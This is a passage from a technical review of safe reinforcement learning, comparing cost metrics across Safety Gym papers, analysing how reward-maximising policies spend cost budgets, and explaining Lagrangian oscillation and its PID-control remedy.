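Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Safe CoR*, a paper on learning from two kinds of expert demonstration, plot a "cost rate" that they define as the average cost per step, and draw the limit at 0.025 for the goal task. This is probably the rate of the current policy, because they count violations over training separately. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023), which trains robots from camera images, gives the training quantity a different name, "cost regret". The terms line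 up as follows:

| Source | Over all of training | For the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Cost rate | Average episodic sum of costs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Total cost rate | Episodic cost rate |
| *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* | Cost regret | Cost return |
| *SafeDreamer* | Cost rate | Cost return |
| Kwon and colleagues | Total constraint violations | Cost rate |

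*SafeDreamer* states that its cost rate uses costs from training, while its return and episode cost come from ten test episodes during which the networks do not change. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports return, cost and cost rate in separate columns for the Safety Gym tasks. If a paper gives only a number near 0.025 and calls it a "cost rate", the reader has to find the definition before comparing it with other results.

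### Scores relative to unconstrained PPO

Returns and costs vary widely between tasks, so Ray and colleagues rescale them before averaging. The reference is PPO trained on reward alone, whose scores on each task become 1:

- Normalised return = J_r / (PPO's J_r)
- Normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / (PPO's J_c − d)
- Normalised cost rate = ρ_c / (PPO's ρ_c)

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" averages PPO's return and episode cost over the last five training epochs to reduce noise. The cost rate is already an average over the whole run, so the paper uses its final value. The paper also sets a minimum of one millionth for the divisor in the violation score, in case PPO stays within the budget on some task.

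The violation score ignores how far a policy is under budget, so a low cost on one task cannot offset a violation on another. In Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues instead divide the cost by the limit, so a score of 1.00 means the policy used exactly its budget. With a limit of 25, a cost of 10 becomes 0.4 and a cost of 40 becomes 1.6. This score is easier to read for a single task and shows how much of the budget a policy leaves unused. But those two scores average to 1.00, which looks like compliance even though one task is over budget. On the 2019 measure, the same two costs average to more than zero, which shows that there was a violation.

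The 2019 scores also have a weakness, because their meaning depends on how unsafe PPO was. If PPO averages 100 unsafe steps per episode, a policy with a normalised violation of 0.026 is about 2 steps over a budget of 25. The reference can be far higher in a speed-limit task. *OmniSafe* reports a cost of 933 for unconstrained TRPO on the Ant robot. With a reference that high, a policy with the same score would be nearly 24 steps over, bringing its total cost to almost twice the budget.

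The normalised cost rate does not show whether training stayed within 0.025 either, because it is divided by PPO's cost rate on the task. A cost rate of 0.025 becomes 0.5 if PPO's rate is 0.05, and 0.125 if PPO's rate is 0.2.

### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained environments, with three random seeds each. These are the averages at the end of training:

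| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods roughly met the budget. Their violations are slightly above zero, but noise around the limit would produce a small positive average because the score cannot go below zero. Their returns were two-thirds to three-quarters lower than PPO's. CPO kept most of PPO's return, but its violation was 59% of PPO's, so the ranking rule places it below both Lagrangian methods.

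CPO's failure to meet its constraints surprised Ray and colleagues, since it had met them in the paper that introduced it. They attribute the failure to approximation error, which Achiam explains in more detail. CPO constrains a surrogate, which approximates the new policy's expected cost and can be calculated from data the algorithm already has. In the experiments the surrogate stayed within its limit while the real cost did not, so he concludes that the two had diverged. The 2019 version also left out a learned predictor of failures that the original CPO experiments had used.

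Over the 18 environments, TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but also a higher cost rate. Dividing return by cost rate, as *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does, would give 1.25 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 1.21 for CPO, 1.0 for PPO and 0.98 for PPO-Lagrangian. This would rank PPO-Lagrangian below PPO, which ignores safety altogether, and that is a good reason to apply the budget before any such ratio.

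The averages also combine tasks with very different results. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.354 at level 1 and 0.126 at level 2, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.509 and 0.153. For researchers with limited computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six environments. It has only one level 2 task and one Doggo task, so it is considerably easier than the full set. TRPO-Lagrangian's normalised return is 0.565 on those six environments and 0.331 on all 18.

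These figures come from 2019 algorithms with hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues warn against reading them as the best each method can do. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues reported a better trade-off between return and cost with a modified multiplier.

### Low cost from a robot that does not do its task

Separating the results by robot changes what the averages seem to show. The normalised returns were:

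| Algorithm | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 |

On the six Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of zero, a violation of 0.021 and a cost rate about a fifth of PPO's. Doggo has to learn to walk before it can reach a goal, and a return of zero means that on average it made no useful progress. The scores do not show whether it stood still or wandered about, but in both cases a robot that makes little progress towards a goal has fewer chances to enter a hazard on the way. The two safety scores alone would therefore make PPO-Lagrangian look more successful than it was.

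Unconstrained PPO and TRPO both learned to move Doggo and earned high returns, but Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms "struggle to learn safe locomotion policies". Stooke and colleagues later kept returns relatively high on Doggo's level 2 goal task, so the robot and the benchmark did not make this failure unavoidable. However, they used a budget of 50 and a policy network with memory, so their change to the multiplier may not account for all of the improvement.

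The ranking rule places the 2019 PPO-Lagrangian policy above the CPO policy on Doggo. CPO earned more than half of PPO's return there, but exceeded the budget by slightly more than PPO did. If the budget is a minimum condition for using the robot, this order is right, because nobody should deploy the CPO policy. But the PPO-Lagrangian policy may not be worth deploying either, since a robot with its motors switched off would earn about the same return and might well have a lower cost.

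The same thing can happen with a robot that doesn't have to walk. On a goal task with the Point robot, Kwon and colleagues report a return of 1.55 and a cost of 14.56 for PPO-Lagrangian, and a return of 17.48 and a cost of 24.47 for SDAC, a newer constrained algorithm. Both policies are within the stated limit of 25, but choosing by cost alone would favor PPO-Lagrangian, which barely does the task. These costs may not be counts of unsafe steps, since Kwon and colleagues list only about 1.9 violations per episode for PPO-Lagrangian.

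Taking the training record into account would not correct that choice. PPO-Lagrangian committed about 31,300 violations during training and SDAC about 33,100. If both trained for the same number of steps, and violations are used as a proxy for costs, SDAC's record is slightly worse, so it does not dominate PPO-Lagrangian under the 2019 rule, even though it earned eleven times the return.

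## How a reward-maximising policy spends its cost budget

SDAC's policy on that goal task used nearly all of its budget, which is normal for a good policy. If driving through hazards saves time, a robot that leaves part of its budget unused gives up reward it could earn within the constraint.

### Why the best policy uses the whole budget

Suppose the budget is 25, one policy has an average cost of 15, and another earns more reward at an average cost of 35. A robot could choose between them at random at the start of each episode. The more often it chose the second policy, the more reward it would earn on average, and it could do so in up to half of its episodes before its average cost exceeded 25. The policy with a cost of 15 therefore cannot be the best one within the budget. The same argument rules out every policy that is under budget, as long as some other policy has a higher return.

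If a policy with the highest possible return already has a cost of no more than d, the constraint does not bind and the Lagrange multiplier λ is zero. In general, the solution satisfies λ(J_c − d) = 0, so if λ is positive, the cost exactly equals the budget.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls a constraint tight if it binds and loose if it does not. Its loose examples are simulated robots that must hop or walk forwards without falling over. A fallen robot covers no ground, so the policy that covers the most ground also stays upright. Lava on the way to a goal usually makes the constraint tight, as do Safety Gym's hazards, because the best route on an empty floor would cross them.

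### An episode with 17 shortcuts

Suppose that an episode offers 17 shortcuts through hazards and that each takes five unsafe steps. The rewards below come on top of whatever the robot earns on safe routes:

| Number of shortcuts | Extra reward for each | Extra reward per unsafe step | Cost of taking them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50 |

A policy trained on reward alone takes all 17 shortcuts, for an extra reward of 15 and a cost of 85. With a budget of 25, the best policy takes the shortcuts that give the most reward per unsafe step. The three worth 2 use 15 steps, and the remaining 10 are enough for two of those worth 1, for a total extra reward of 8. A policy that took five of the 17 at random would have the same cost but earn only about 4.4 on average.

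The penalty corresponding to this solution is λ = 0.2 per unsafe step. A shortcut worth 1 then incurs a penalty of 5 × 0.2 = 1, so taking it and skipping it score the same. If the penalty is slightly higher, the best policy skips all four of these shortcuts and incurs a cost of 15. If it is slightly lower, the policy takes all four and incurs a cost of 35. The penalty therefore determines which kinds of shortcut are worth taking, but not how many of the borderline kind to take.

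A robot could take exactly two of the borderline shortcuts in every episode, or it could alternate between taking none in one episode and all four in the next. Both policies have an average cost of 25 and an average extra reward of 8, so their J_r and J_c are the same, but the alternating robot's cost exceeds 25 in half its episodes.

Other budgets give other prices:

| Budget | What the best policy takes | Extra reward | λ |
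|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two worth 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 25 | All worth 2, two worth 1 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 50 | All worth 2 or 1, three worth 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | All 17 | 15 | 0 |

The shadow price of the budget is the extra reward the policy could earn with one more step of budget. It falls as the budget grows, because the policy has already taken the better shortcuts. Once the budget reaches 85 steps, increasing it adds no reward, and with a budget of 100 the best policy leaves 15 steps unused.

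This spending is strategic only in the sense that the unsafe contacts happen where they bring the most reward. This does not imply intent, because training has only adjusted the policy to score well on reward minus weighted cost. A clumsy robot that blunders into hazards for 25 steps per episode incurs the same cost without being strategic. If the designer moved the goals so that different shortcuts brought the most reward, the strategic robot's contacts would shift to those shortcuts after retraining, but there would be no particular reason to expect the same of the clumsy robot's contacts.

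### Do trained agents settle at the budget?

Trained agents often end up at the budget, even though the argument so far concerns the best possible policy, which training may not find. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) uses PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline for a new method, with nine million steps per run and five random seeds. It reports that PPO-Lagrangian "always converges to the cost threshold" in two Safety Gym tasks, Goal with Car and Button with Point. PPO-Lagrangian also finished near the threshold with a drone that had to circle between two boundaries and with a robot arm that had to reach a point without entering an unsafe region.

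It stayed well below the threshold on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The robot earns reward for distance covered in either direction and incurs a cost if it goes more than three units to the left of the origin. Running right earns as much per metre and incurs no cost, so this constraint may not bind. Ganai and colleagues' own method had no violations there and the highest reward of all the constrained methods. Unconstrained PPO did run backwards, but they explain that running backwards is easier to learn, which does not mean it earns more in the end.

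Changing the budget and checking whether the cost changes with it gives stronger evidence. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) did this in *HASARD*, using a benchmark built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only the game's images. (Tomilin is also the first author of CRAX.) They trained PPO-Lagrangian on the easiest level of six tasks with the default budget, a higher one and a lower one. The cost rose with the higher budget and fell with the lower one, and tighter budgets gave lower rewards. In some tasks the reward changed out of proportion to the budget, as it does in the shortcut example, where doubling the budget from 25 to 50 raises the extra reward by only 44%.

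Most of HASARD's costs measure lost health, excess weight, harmful items picked up or bystanders killed, depending on the task, rather than counting unsafe steps. The sweep supports the general claim that trained agents use up their cost budget, but it does not test Safety Gym's indicator cost and covers only one algorithm.

Other results from HASARD show that an agent can use its whole budget and get little for it. In the Precipice Plunge task, the agent earns reward for descending a cave and incurs a cost for damage from falls:

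| Method, easiest level | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 243.4 | 475.6 |
| PPO with the cost subtracted from the reward | 237.7 | 0.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 147.2 | 45.0 |

An agent could earn nearly all the reward with almost no damage, but PPO-Lagrangian's agent earned far less and still finished close to the budget, which is evidently 50. Something similar happened at the middle level of Armament Burden, in which the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and too heavy a load incurs a cost and slows it down. An agent trained on reward minus cost earned a reward of 7.59 at a cost of 6.2, while PPO-Lagrangian's earned 4.50 at a cost of 53.5.

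The likely reason is that Lagrangian training lowers the penalty weight on cost whenever cost is below the budget. This weakens the pressure against unsafe contact, whether or not the extra contact earns much reward. In a task with a tight constraint, the best policy has a cost equal to the budget, but a mediocre policy can too.

### Evidence that contacts are selective

Average costs cannot show whether an agent chooses its contacts well. The best indirect evidence in HASARD comes from comparing agents with and without a constraint. The table compares unconstrained PPO with PPO under the PID-controlled multiplier of Stooke and colleagues, again at the easiest level:

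| Task | Cost without constraint | Cost with constraint | Fall in cost | Fall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 109.3 | 49.8 | 54% | 7% |
| Volcanic Venture | 172.9 | 50.5 | 71% | 12% |
| Remedy Rush | 52.4 | 4.9 | 91% | 25% |
| Collateral Damage | 41.1 | 5.0 | 88% | 45% |
| Precipice Plunge | 475.6 | 43.9 | 91% | 5% |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 14.3 | 5.3 | 63% | 11% |

In every task, the cost fell by a much larger percentage than the reward. This would happen if the agent gave up its least rewarding contacts first. In the shortcut example, keeping only the best five of 17 shortcuts cuts the cost by 71% and the extra reward by 47%. The same pattern would also appear if the agent gave up contacts at random but earned most of its reward on safe steps, so these figures are not enough to show that the agent was selective.

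Tomilin and colleagues also mapped where agents went, combining the 1,000 most recent episodes into a heatmap of the floor. In Precipice Plunge, the unconstrained agent leapt straight down, while the constrained one followed the winding path. In Volcanic Venture, where the agent collects items among pools of lava, the unconstrained agent circled the whole area, while the constrained one stayed mostly in the middle. In Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items among harmful ones, the maps show how its movement changed during training. It first wandered at random, then collected greedily at high cost, then hardly moved, and finally covered more ground again within its budget.

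These maps are good evidence that constrained agents learn different routes, but weak evidence that they spend their budget strategically, because they don't show which visits incurred a cost or what the agent gained from them. A direct test would record every hazard crossing, estimate how much longer a safe detour would have taken, and compare the crossings the agent made with those it passed up. If the agent spends strategically, the crossings it makes should save more time than the ones it passes up would have.

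### Does the policy need to know how much budget is left?

Sun and colleagues claim that a policy with a cost budget must take its past cost into account at every step. They conclude that its input must include the remaining budget and the number of steps left in the episode.

However, the constraint they write down limits the expected total cost, and the claim is wrong for that constraint. Once λ is fixed, each step is worth its reward minus λ times its cost. The robot's next action cannot change its past cost, and the future depends only on the robot's present situation and the time left. Two robots in the same situation with the same time left therefore have the same best action, even if one has used 5 unsafe steps and the other 40. In his theory of CMDPs, Eitan Altman shows that, in general, an expected-cost constraint has an optimal policy that doesn't need to remember past cost, although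 it may have to choose some actions at random.

In the shortcut example, a robot following such a policy takes every shortcut worth 2, skips every one worth 0.5, and tosses a coin at each one worth 1. It takes two of the shortcuts worth 1 on average, so its average cost is 25 and its average extra reward is 8, the same as for the best policy that keeps count. Its cost in a single episode varies from 15 to 35 and is above 25 in 5 episodes out of 16.

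If the cost limit instead applies to every single episode, the best action depends on the remaining budget. Suppose that a robot has five unsafe steps left and reaches a shortcut that takes all five and earns a reward of 1. There is a 70% chance that another five-step shortcut, worth 2, will turn up later. Waiting for it earns 1.4 on average, so the robot should skip the first shortcut. With ten unsafe steps left, it could take both, so it should take the first. A policy that cannot observe the remaining budget has to leave a safety margin or risk going over the limit.

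A limit on the cost of every episode can also reduce reward. If the budget in the example were 23, a robot that had to meet it only on average could take the three best shortcuts and an average of 1.6 of the next kind, for an extra reward of 7.6. A robot that had to stay within 23 in every episode could take the three best but only one of the next kind, for an extra reward of 7.

Sun and colleagues' claim is correct for this stricter limit, which they may have meant, because elsewhere in the paper they define the permitted policies by the total cost of an episode, not an average. Their experiment does not settle the question for an average budget, because it did not test an agent with a positive average budget and no memory. It compared an agent that observes its remaining budget and time with one that has a budget of zero, and the zero-budget agent had lower cost and higher reward. Ganai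 and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian agents had a positive average budget and ordinary feed-forward networks, which have no memory, and they still settled at the threshold.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

A designer who wants to limit the cost of each episode can add the remaining budget to the state so that the policy can act on it, as Sauté RL does (Sootla et al., 2022). The remaining budget starts at d and falls with every cost. The agent receives the normal reward until the budget drops below zero, and a fixed low reward after that. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the modified task without a Lagrange multiplier.

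Sun and colleagues prove a closely related result for deterministic environments. They track the cost so far and end the episode once it exceeds the budget. If the reward for being cut off is low enough, the best policy in the modified task is also the best policy in the original constrained task.

This stops the robot from offsetting a high-cost episode with a low-cost one, but the robot still has an incentive to use its budget. In the shortcut example, the best policy still takes five shortcuts and uses all 25 steps.

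Sauté RL did poorly in HASARD. Judged against budgets of about 50 and 5, its PPO version was over budget in five of the six tasks at the easiest level and in three at each of the harder levels. In Precipice Plunge at the easiest level, its cost was 424, not far below unconstrained PPO's 476. It was within budget in Armament Burden at that level, but its reward was 2.33, compared with 8.99 for the PID-controlled multiplier.

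The fixed low reward may be one reason the average can be several times the budget. Once an episode is over budget, further damage does not lower the reward any more, so the reward does not discourage it. This result comes from one implementation on tasks with image input and graded costs, and it may be better with a robot that senses hazards by lidar.

Another method spreads the contacts over the episode by limiting the expected cost of each step, for instance to the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. With the usual budget of 25 for 1,000 steps, the limit starts at 0.025. A robot that has used 5 by the halfway point has 20 left for 500 steps, so its limit rises to 0.04. The limit falls to zero once the robot has used all 25.

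Pacing can reduce reward because good shortcuts do not arrive evenly. Suppose a simpler pacing rule releases five unsafe steps every 200 time steps, and the three shortcuts worth 2 all appear just as the first five steps become available. The robot can take only one of them. Even if it later takes all four shortcuts worth 1, its extra reward is 6 instead of 8, for the same 25 unsafe steps.

### Asking whether a violation is avoidable

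Ganai and colleagues object to any positive budget for requirements such as avoiding collisions, because it permits avoidable violations. Their method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), replaces the budget with an estimate of whether the robot can stay safe from its current state.

For a policy π and a state s, φ(s) is the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state at some point if it starts from s and follows π. The maximum of the indicator over a run is 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and φ(s) is the average of that maximum over runs from s. A neural network learns φ from experience, using the rule that φ is 1 in an unsafe state and otherwise equals the expected φ of the next state, slightly discounted.

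Training then weighs two aims, using φ for the safest policy as the weight. Where a violation is avoidable, the policy should maximise reward while keeping expected future cost at zero. Where it is unavoidable, the policy should ignore reward and return to safety with as little further cost as possible. A robot that starts an episode inside a hazard should therefore drive out, and one that starts on open floor should stay out of hazards, whether a shortcut through one is worth 0.5 or 2.

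In the car task, RESPO had the highest reward of the constrained methods, at a cost Ganai and colleagues consider acceptable. In the button task, one competitor earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations as RESPO. RESPO's violations fell almost to zero in the drone task and in a task where a ball had to obey a speed limit. RESPO aims for zero violations, but its Safety Gym results, while good, still included some.

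Setting the budget to zero worked much worse. PPO-Lagrangian then had few violations but a reward close to zero, and Ganai and colleagues explain that the multiplier quickly grew so large that the penalty outweighed the reward. This helps explain why φ matters, since without it the algorithm keeps increasing the penalty for violations that no policy could have avoided.

The method adds another network that needs careful tuning. Its learning rate has to lie between those of the policy and the multiplier. When Ganai and colleagues raised or lowered it tenfold, the reward fell by about half, and a further factor of ten reduced the reward to almost nothing. They prove convergence only for finite problems, and only to a locally optimal policy.

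The question can also be whether the robot can finish the episode within its remaining budget, rather than whether it can avoid every violation. A robot that needs three more steps to leave a hazard can't do so within a remaining budget of two steps, but can within a budget of ten. This gives warning before the budget runs out, but the network has to learn the answer for every combination of position and remaining budget. It also brings back the incentive to use the budget, because a robot with ten steps left may use them.

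### Ending the episode at the first contact

In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues set the cost budget to zero and end the episode as soon as the robot incurs a cost. A robot that enters a hazard therefore loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

They also argue that this saves training time, because the learner doesn't have to explore what happens after a violation. For small deterministic problems, they show that the worst-case loss during learning is larger without early termination, by a factor of at least |S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1), where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of unsafe ones. With 1,000 states of which 400 are unsafe, the factor is about 1.7. The proof assumes that a robot cannot leave the unsafe states once it has entered them, but a robot can leave Safety Gym's hazards.

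Early termination also limits what the robot gets to see. An untrained robot soon hits something, so it gathers experience mostly near its starting point. Sun and colleagues address this with a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps and helps the policy to generalise to places it has rarely visited. They combined this network with TD3, an algorithm that reuses old experience, and compared the result with standard methods:

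- In a maze with lava, their method succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on the easy version and 8 of 10 on the hard one. PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in 3 and 1, and CPO in 4 and 0.
- In the level 1 Goal task with Point and with Car, and in a task of gathering apples among bombs, it reached the best combination of high reward and low cost.

The usual budgets for these last tasks are 25, 50 and 0.1, so the results show that a good policy need not use them. The results do not isolate the effect of ending episodes early, because the method also differs from PPO-Lagrangian in its learning algorithm, network and budget. Plain TD3 succeeded in only 2 of 10 runs on each maze.

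Ending the episode is not always enough to deter a policy from entering hazards. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, changed the level 1 Goal task with Point so that entering a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They trained TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on it, the last two with a cost budget of zero, and averaged the results over ten seeds. All three learned to take risky routes to the goal, collecting reward over short episodes that often ended in a hazard. The penalty of 1 did not outweigh the reward for progress that the robot could collect before entering a hazard.

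TRPO-Lagrangian accumulated more cost than CPO, the reverse of their order in the 2019 benchmark, where CPO's average cost rate was more than twice TRPO-Lagrangian's. Nangue Tasse and colleagues nevertheless call the result consistent with that benchmark. Ending episodes early may have changed the ranking, in which case results from the modified task do not carry over to the original.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues' remedy is a penalty large enough that no reward can make up for it. They calculate it from the lowest and highest reward for a single step, R_min and R_max, and two properties of the environment:

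penalty = min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish an episode. C measures how much the robot's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and close to 0 in one dominated by chance. If rewards lie between −0.1 and 1, D is 50 and C is 1, the penalty is −1.1 × 50 = −55. If C is only 0.5, the penalty doubles to −110. They prove that any larger penalty ensures that the best policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending, whatever else the task rewards. They also claim that no smaller penalty is enough, but in their own four-state example a smaller one sometimes is.

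D and C are hard to measure, so in practice the algorithm tracks the lowest and highest values it has predicted for any state and sets the penalty to the lowest minus the highest. If the predictions range from −5 to 20, the penalty is −25. In the modified Goal task, this greatly reduced the share of episodes that ended in a hazard. The robot still learned to reach goals, but its returns were lower than those of the other methods.

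With a penalty that large, even the three best shortcuts in the example are not worth taking, so the robot gives up the whole extra reward of 8. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their policies are very risk-averse and that the method treats all unsafe endings as equally bad, although breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. The method also applies only where the unsafe event ends the episode.

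Under the strictest rules, the agent may also learn to do nothing. HASARD includes a version of each task in which a violation ends the episode or brings a severe setback. In this version, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 1.15 or less in five of the six tasks, compared with 7.5 to 42.4 under the ordinary budget. In the sixth, Precipice Plunge, the agent learned to climb down without falling and earned 194, more than the 147 it earned when the budget allowed some damage.

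A setback within the task can also keep costs low without any cost signal. In the strict version of Armament Burden, an agent that exceeds its carrying capacity loses every weapon it holds. Unconstrained PPO learned to avoid the heavier weapons because overloading no longer earned it any reward, and its average cost was 0.70. For tasks that agents stopped attempting, Tomilin and colleagues suggest starting with a generous budget and lowering it to zero during training, but they leave this for future research.

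## Why Lagrangian training swings around the budget

PPO-Lagrangian has to find the right multiplier while the policy is still learning, and the search makes the cost swing above and below the budget. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average episode cost with the budget and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. With η = 0.001 and a budget of 25, an average of 45 unsafe steps per episode raises λ by 0.02, and an average of 5 lowers it by 0.02. The rule keeps λ from going below zero because a negative penalty would reward the robot for entering hazards.

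### One cycle of cost and multiplier

Suppose λ starts at zero, the policy averages 45 unsafe steps, and a λ of 0.2 would eventually bring the average down to the budget of 25 and hold it there. λ reaches 0.2 after a dozen or so updates, but PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update, so the cost may still be 35. λ keeps rising while the cost is over budget, so it might be 0.3 by the time the cost falls to 25.

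At that moment the cost is on budget, but the penalty is 50% too high, so the policy becomes more cautious and the cost drops well below 25. This makes λ fall, but the policy remains too cautious until λ is back to 0.2. The cost is still below budget at that point, so λ keeps falling. By the time the cost has climbed back to 25, the penalty is too low to keep it there, and the cost overshoots again.

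λ is therefore highest when the cost crosses the budget on the way down and lowest when the cost crosses it on the way up. Its peaks come a quarter of a cycle after the peaks in cost. Stooke and colleagues saw this lag in their training curves for Doggo on a Button task and recognised it as a mark of badly tuned integral control.

The update rule that causes the swings also keeps the average cost over a full cycle within the budget. The rule is an integral controller, which bases its output on the running sum of past errors. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses, where a cost below the budget counts as a negative excess. If λ starts and ends a cycle at the same value without hitting zero, the excesses cancelled out and the cost averaged exactly 25. If λ hit zero along the way, the average was 25 or less.

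Mathematicians have proved that Lagrangian training converges under assumptions that usually include λ changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues object that a slowly changing λ lets many policies break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. There may also be no single value for λ to settle at, because the best policy's cost can jump when λ crosses a critical value, as it does from 35 to 15 in the shortcut example.

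### A toy model

Two equations are enough to reproduce the swings. Let x be the excess cost and y the distance of the multiplier from the value that would hold the cost steady. The units of y are such that one unit lowers the cost by one step per update. A prime marks the value after the next update:

x' = x − y

y' = y + 0.01x

This toy model has no robot, noise or neural network. Each update rotates the vector (x, 10y) by about 5.7 degrees and lengthens it by about 0.5%. A full rotation takes about 63 updates, so each peak in the excess is about 37% higher than the one before.

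The swings grow because the policy responds to the multiplier from one update earlier. If the first equation used y' instead of y, the swings would neither grow nor shrink. Real swings can't grow forever, because a cost can't be negative. Starting from a cost of 45, the toy model falls to about −7 at its second trough, so it is only useful near the budget.

Now let the penalty also depend on the present excess, by replacing y with y + 0.1x in the first equation:

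x' = x − (y + 0.1x)

The swings now shrink by about 5% per update. With a budget of 25 and a starting cost of 45, the two versions compare as follows:

| Update | Cost, accumulated excess only | Cost, present excess added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 16 | 24.5 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 1.6 | 20.1 |
| 47 | 24.3 | 25.2 |
| 63 | 52.4 | 26.2 |

The added term raises the penalty immediately when the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it as soon as the cost starts to fall. When the cost reaches the budget of 25, the term is zero, and a smaller accumulated penalty is left to push the cost lower.

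### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues proposed this remedy in 2020, together with a third term that depends on how fast the cost is rising. Engineers call the combination PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the present excess, J_c − d. I is the running sum of the excesses, which the algorithm keeps at or above zero. ∂ is the recent rise in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. When K_P and K_D are zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian update, with K_I in place of η.

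Stooke and colleagues build their theoretical argument on work by Platt and Barr, who showed in 1988 that a system trained with a Lagrange multiplier behaves like a weight on a spring. The excess cost supplies the force, and the curvature of the reward and cost functions supplies the friction. The swings die out if there is enough friction in every direction, but the toy model has none. Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds friction in the direction in which the cost changes and never removes any. Their argument assumes smooth functions and exact gradients, so they also tested the method on Safety Gym, where neither assumption holds.

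They used four environments covering all three robots:

| Robot and task | Level | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 1 | 25 |
| Car, Button | 1 | 50 |
| Doggo, Goal | 2 | 50 |
| Doggo, Button | 1 | 200, with some runs at 50, 100 and 150 |

For each environment, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude and set K_P to 0, 0.25 or 1, averaging four runs per setting. They chose the gains by hand. The ordinary method and the new one used the same PPO code, so comparing them isolates the effect of the multiplier rule better than comparing the new method with the 2019 baselines would.

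The ordinary update oscillated or overshot in most of the Safety Gym environments tested. In the Doggo Goal task, raising K_I made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared. Similarly, when the toy model starts with the cost at the budget and the multiplier too low, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.04 roughly halves the height of the first swing and the length of the cycle.

But a high K_I also lowered the return. To see why, Stooke and colleagues looked at the weight that training gives to cost, λ/(1 + λ), with the rest going to reward. With K_I at 0.1, this weight jumped between its extremes, so the policy kept switching between learning to earn reward and learning to avoid cost. With K_I at 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the policy could learn about reward at every update.

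In the Doggo Goal task, the proportional term reduced most swings to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high for any K_I below 0.1. Over whole runs, the proportional term gave combinations of high final return and low accumulated violation, measured by the paper's cost figure of merit, that the ordinary update did not reach at any K_I tested. In all four environments, it lowered the accumulated violation when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

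The derivative term can add a penalty before the cost has ever exceeded the budget, which the other two terms cannot do. Suppose the budget is 25, the cost rises from 10 to 16, and the integral term is zero. With K_P = 0.1, the proportional term is −0.9. With K_D = 0.3, the derivative term is 1.8, so λ is 0.9 although the cost is still 9 below the budget. If the cost then fell back to 10, the derivative term would be zero and would not slow the improvement.

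In the Doggo Button task, the derivative term removed the initial overshoot with and without a proportional term. Stooke and colleagues also raised the budget partway through training, from 10 to 35 for Point and from 50 to 100 for Car. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less. A slow rise gives someone monitoring a real robot more time to intervene. The derivative term is sensitive to noise, because the difference between two noisy costs is noisier than either cost, so they compared costs 15 updates apart and smoothed the result.

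Gains that suit one task may not suit another. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same, but λ and all the gains have to be ten times larger to have the same effect. To correct for this, Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Training on the Point Goal task then went almost identically with rewards at a tenth of their normal size, at normal size and at ten times normal size.

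### Estimating the pressure on cost

In 2026, researchers proposed using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to adjust the multiplier. This method treats everything that pushes the cost off target as a single disturbance, estimates its size, and cancels it. In Lagrangian training, the main disturbance is the incentive to take more risk for more reward, and this incentive changes as the policy improves.

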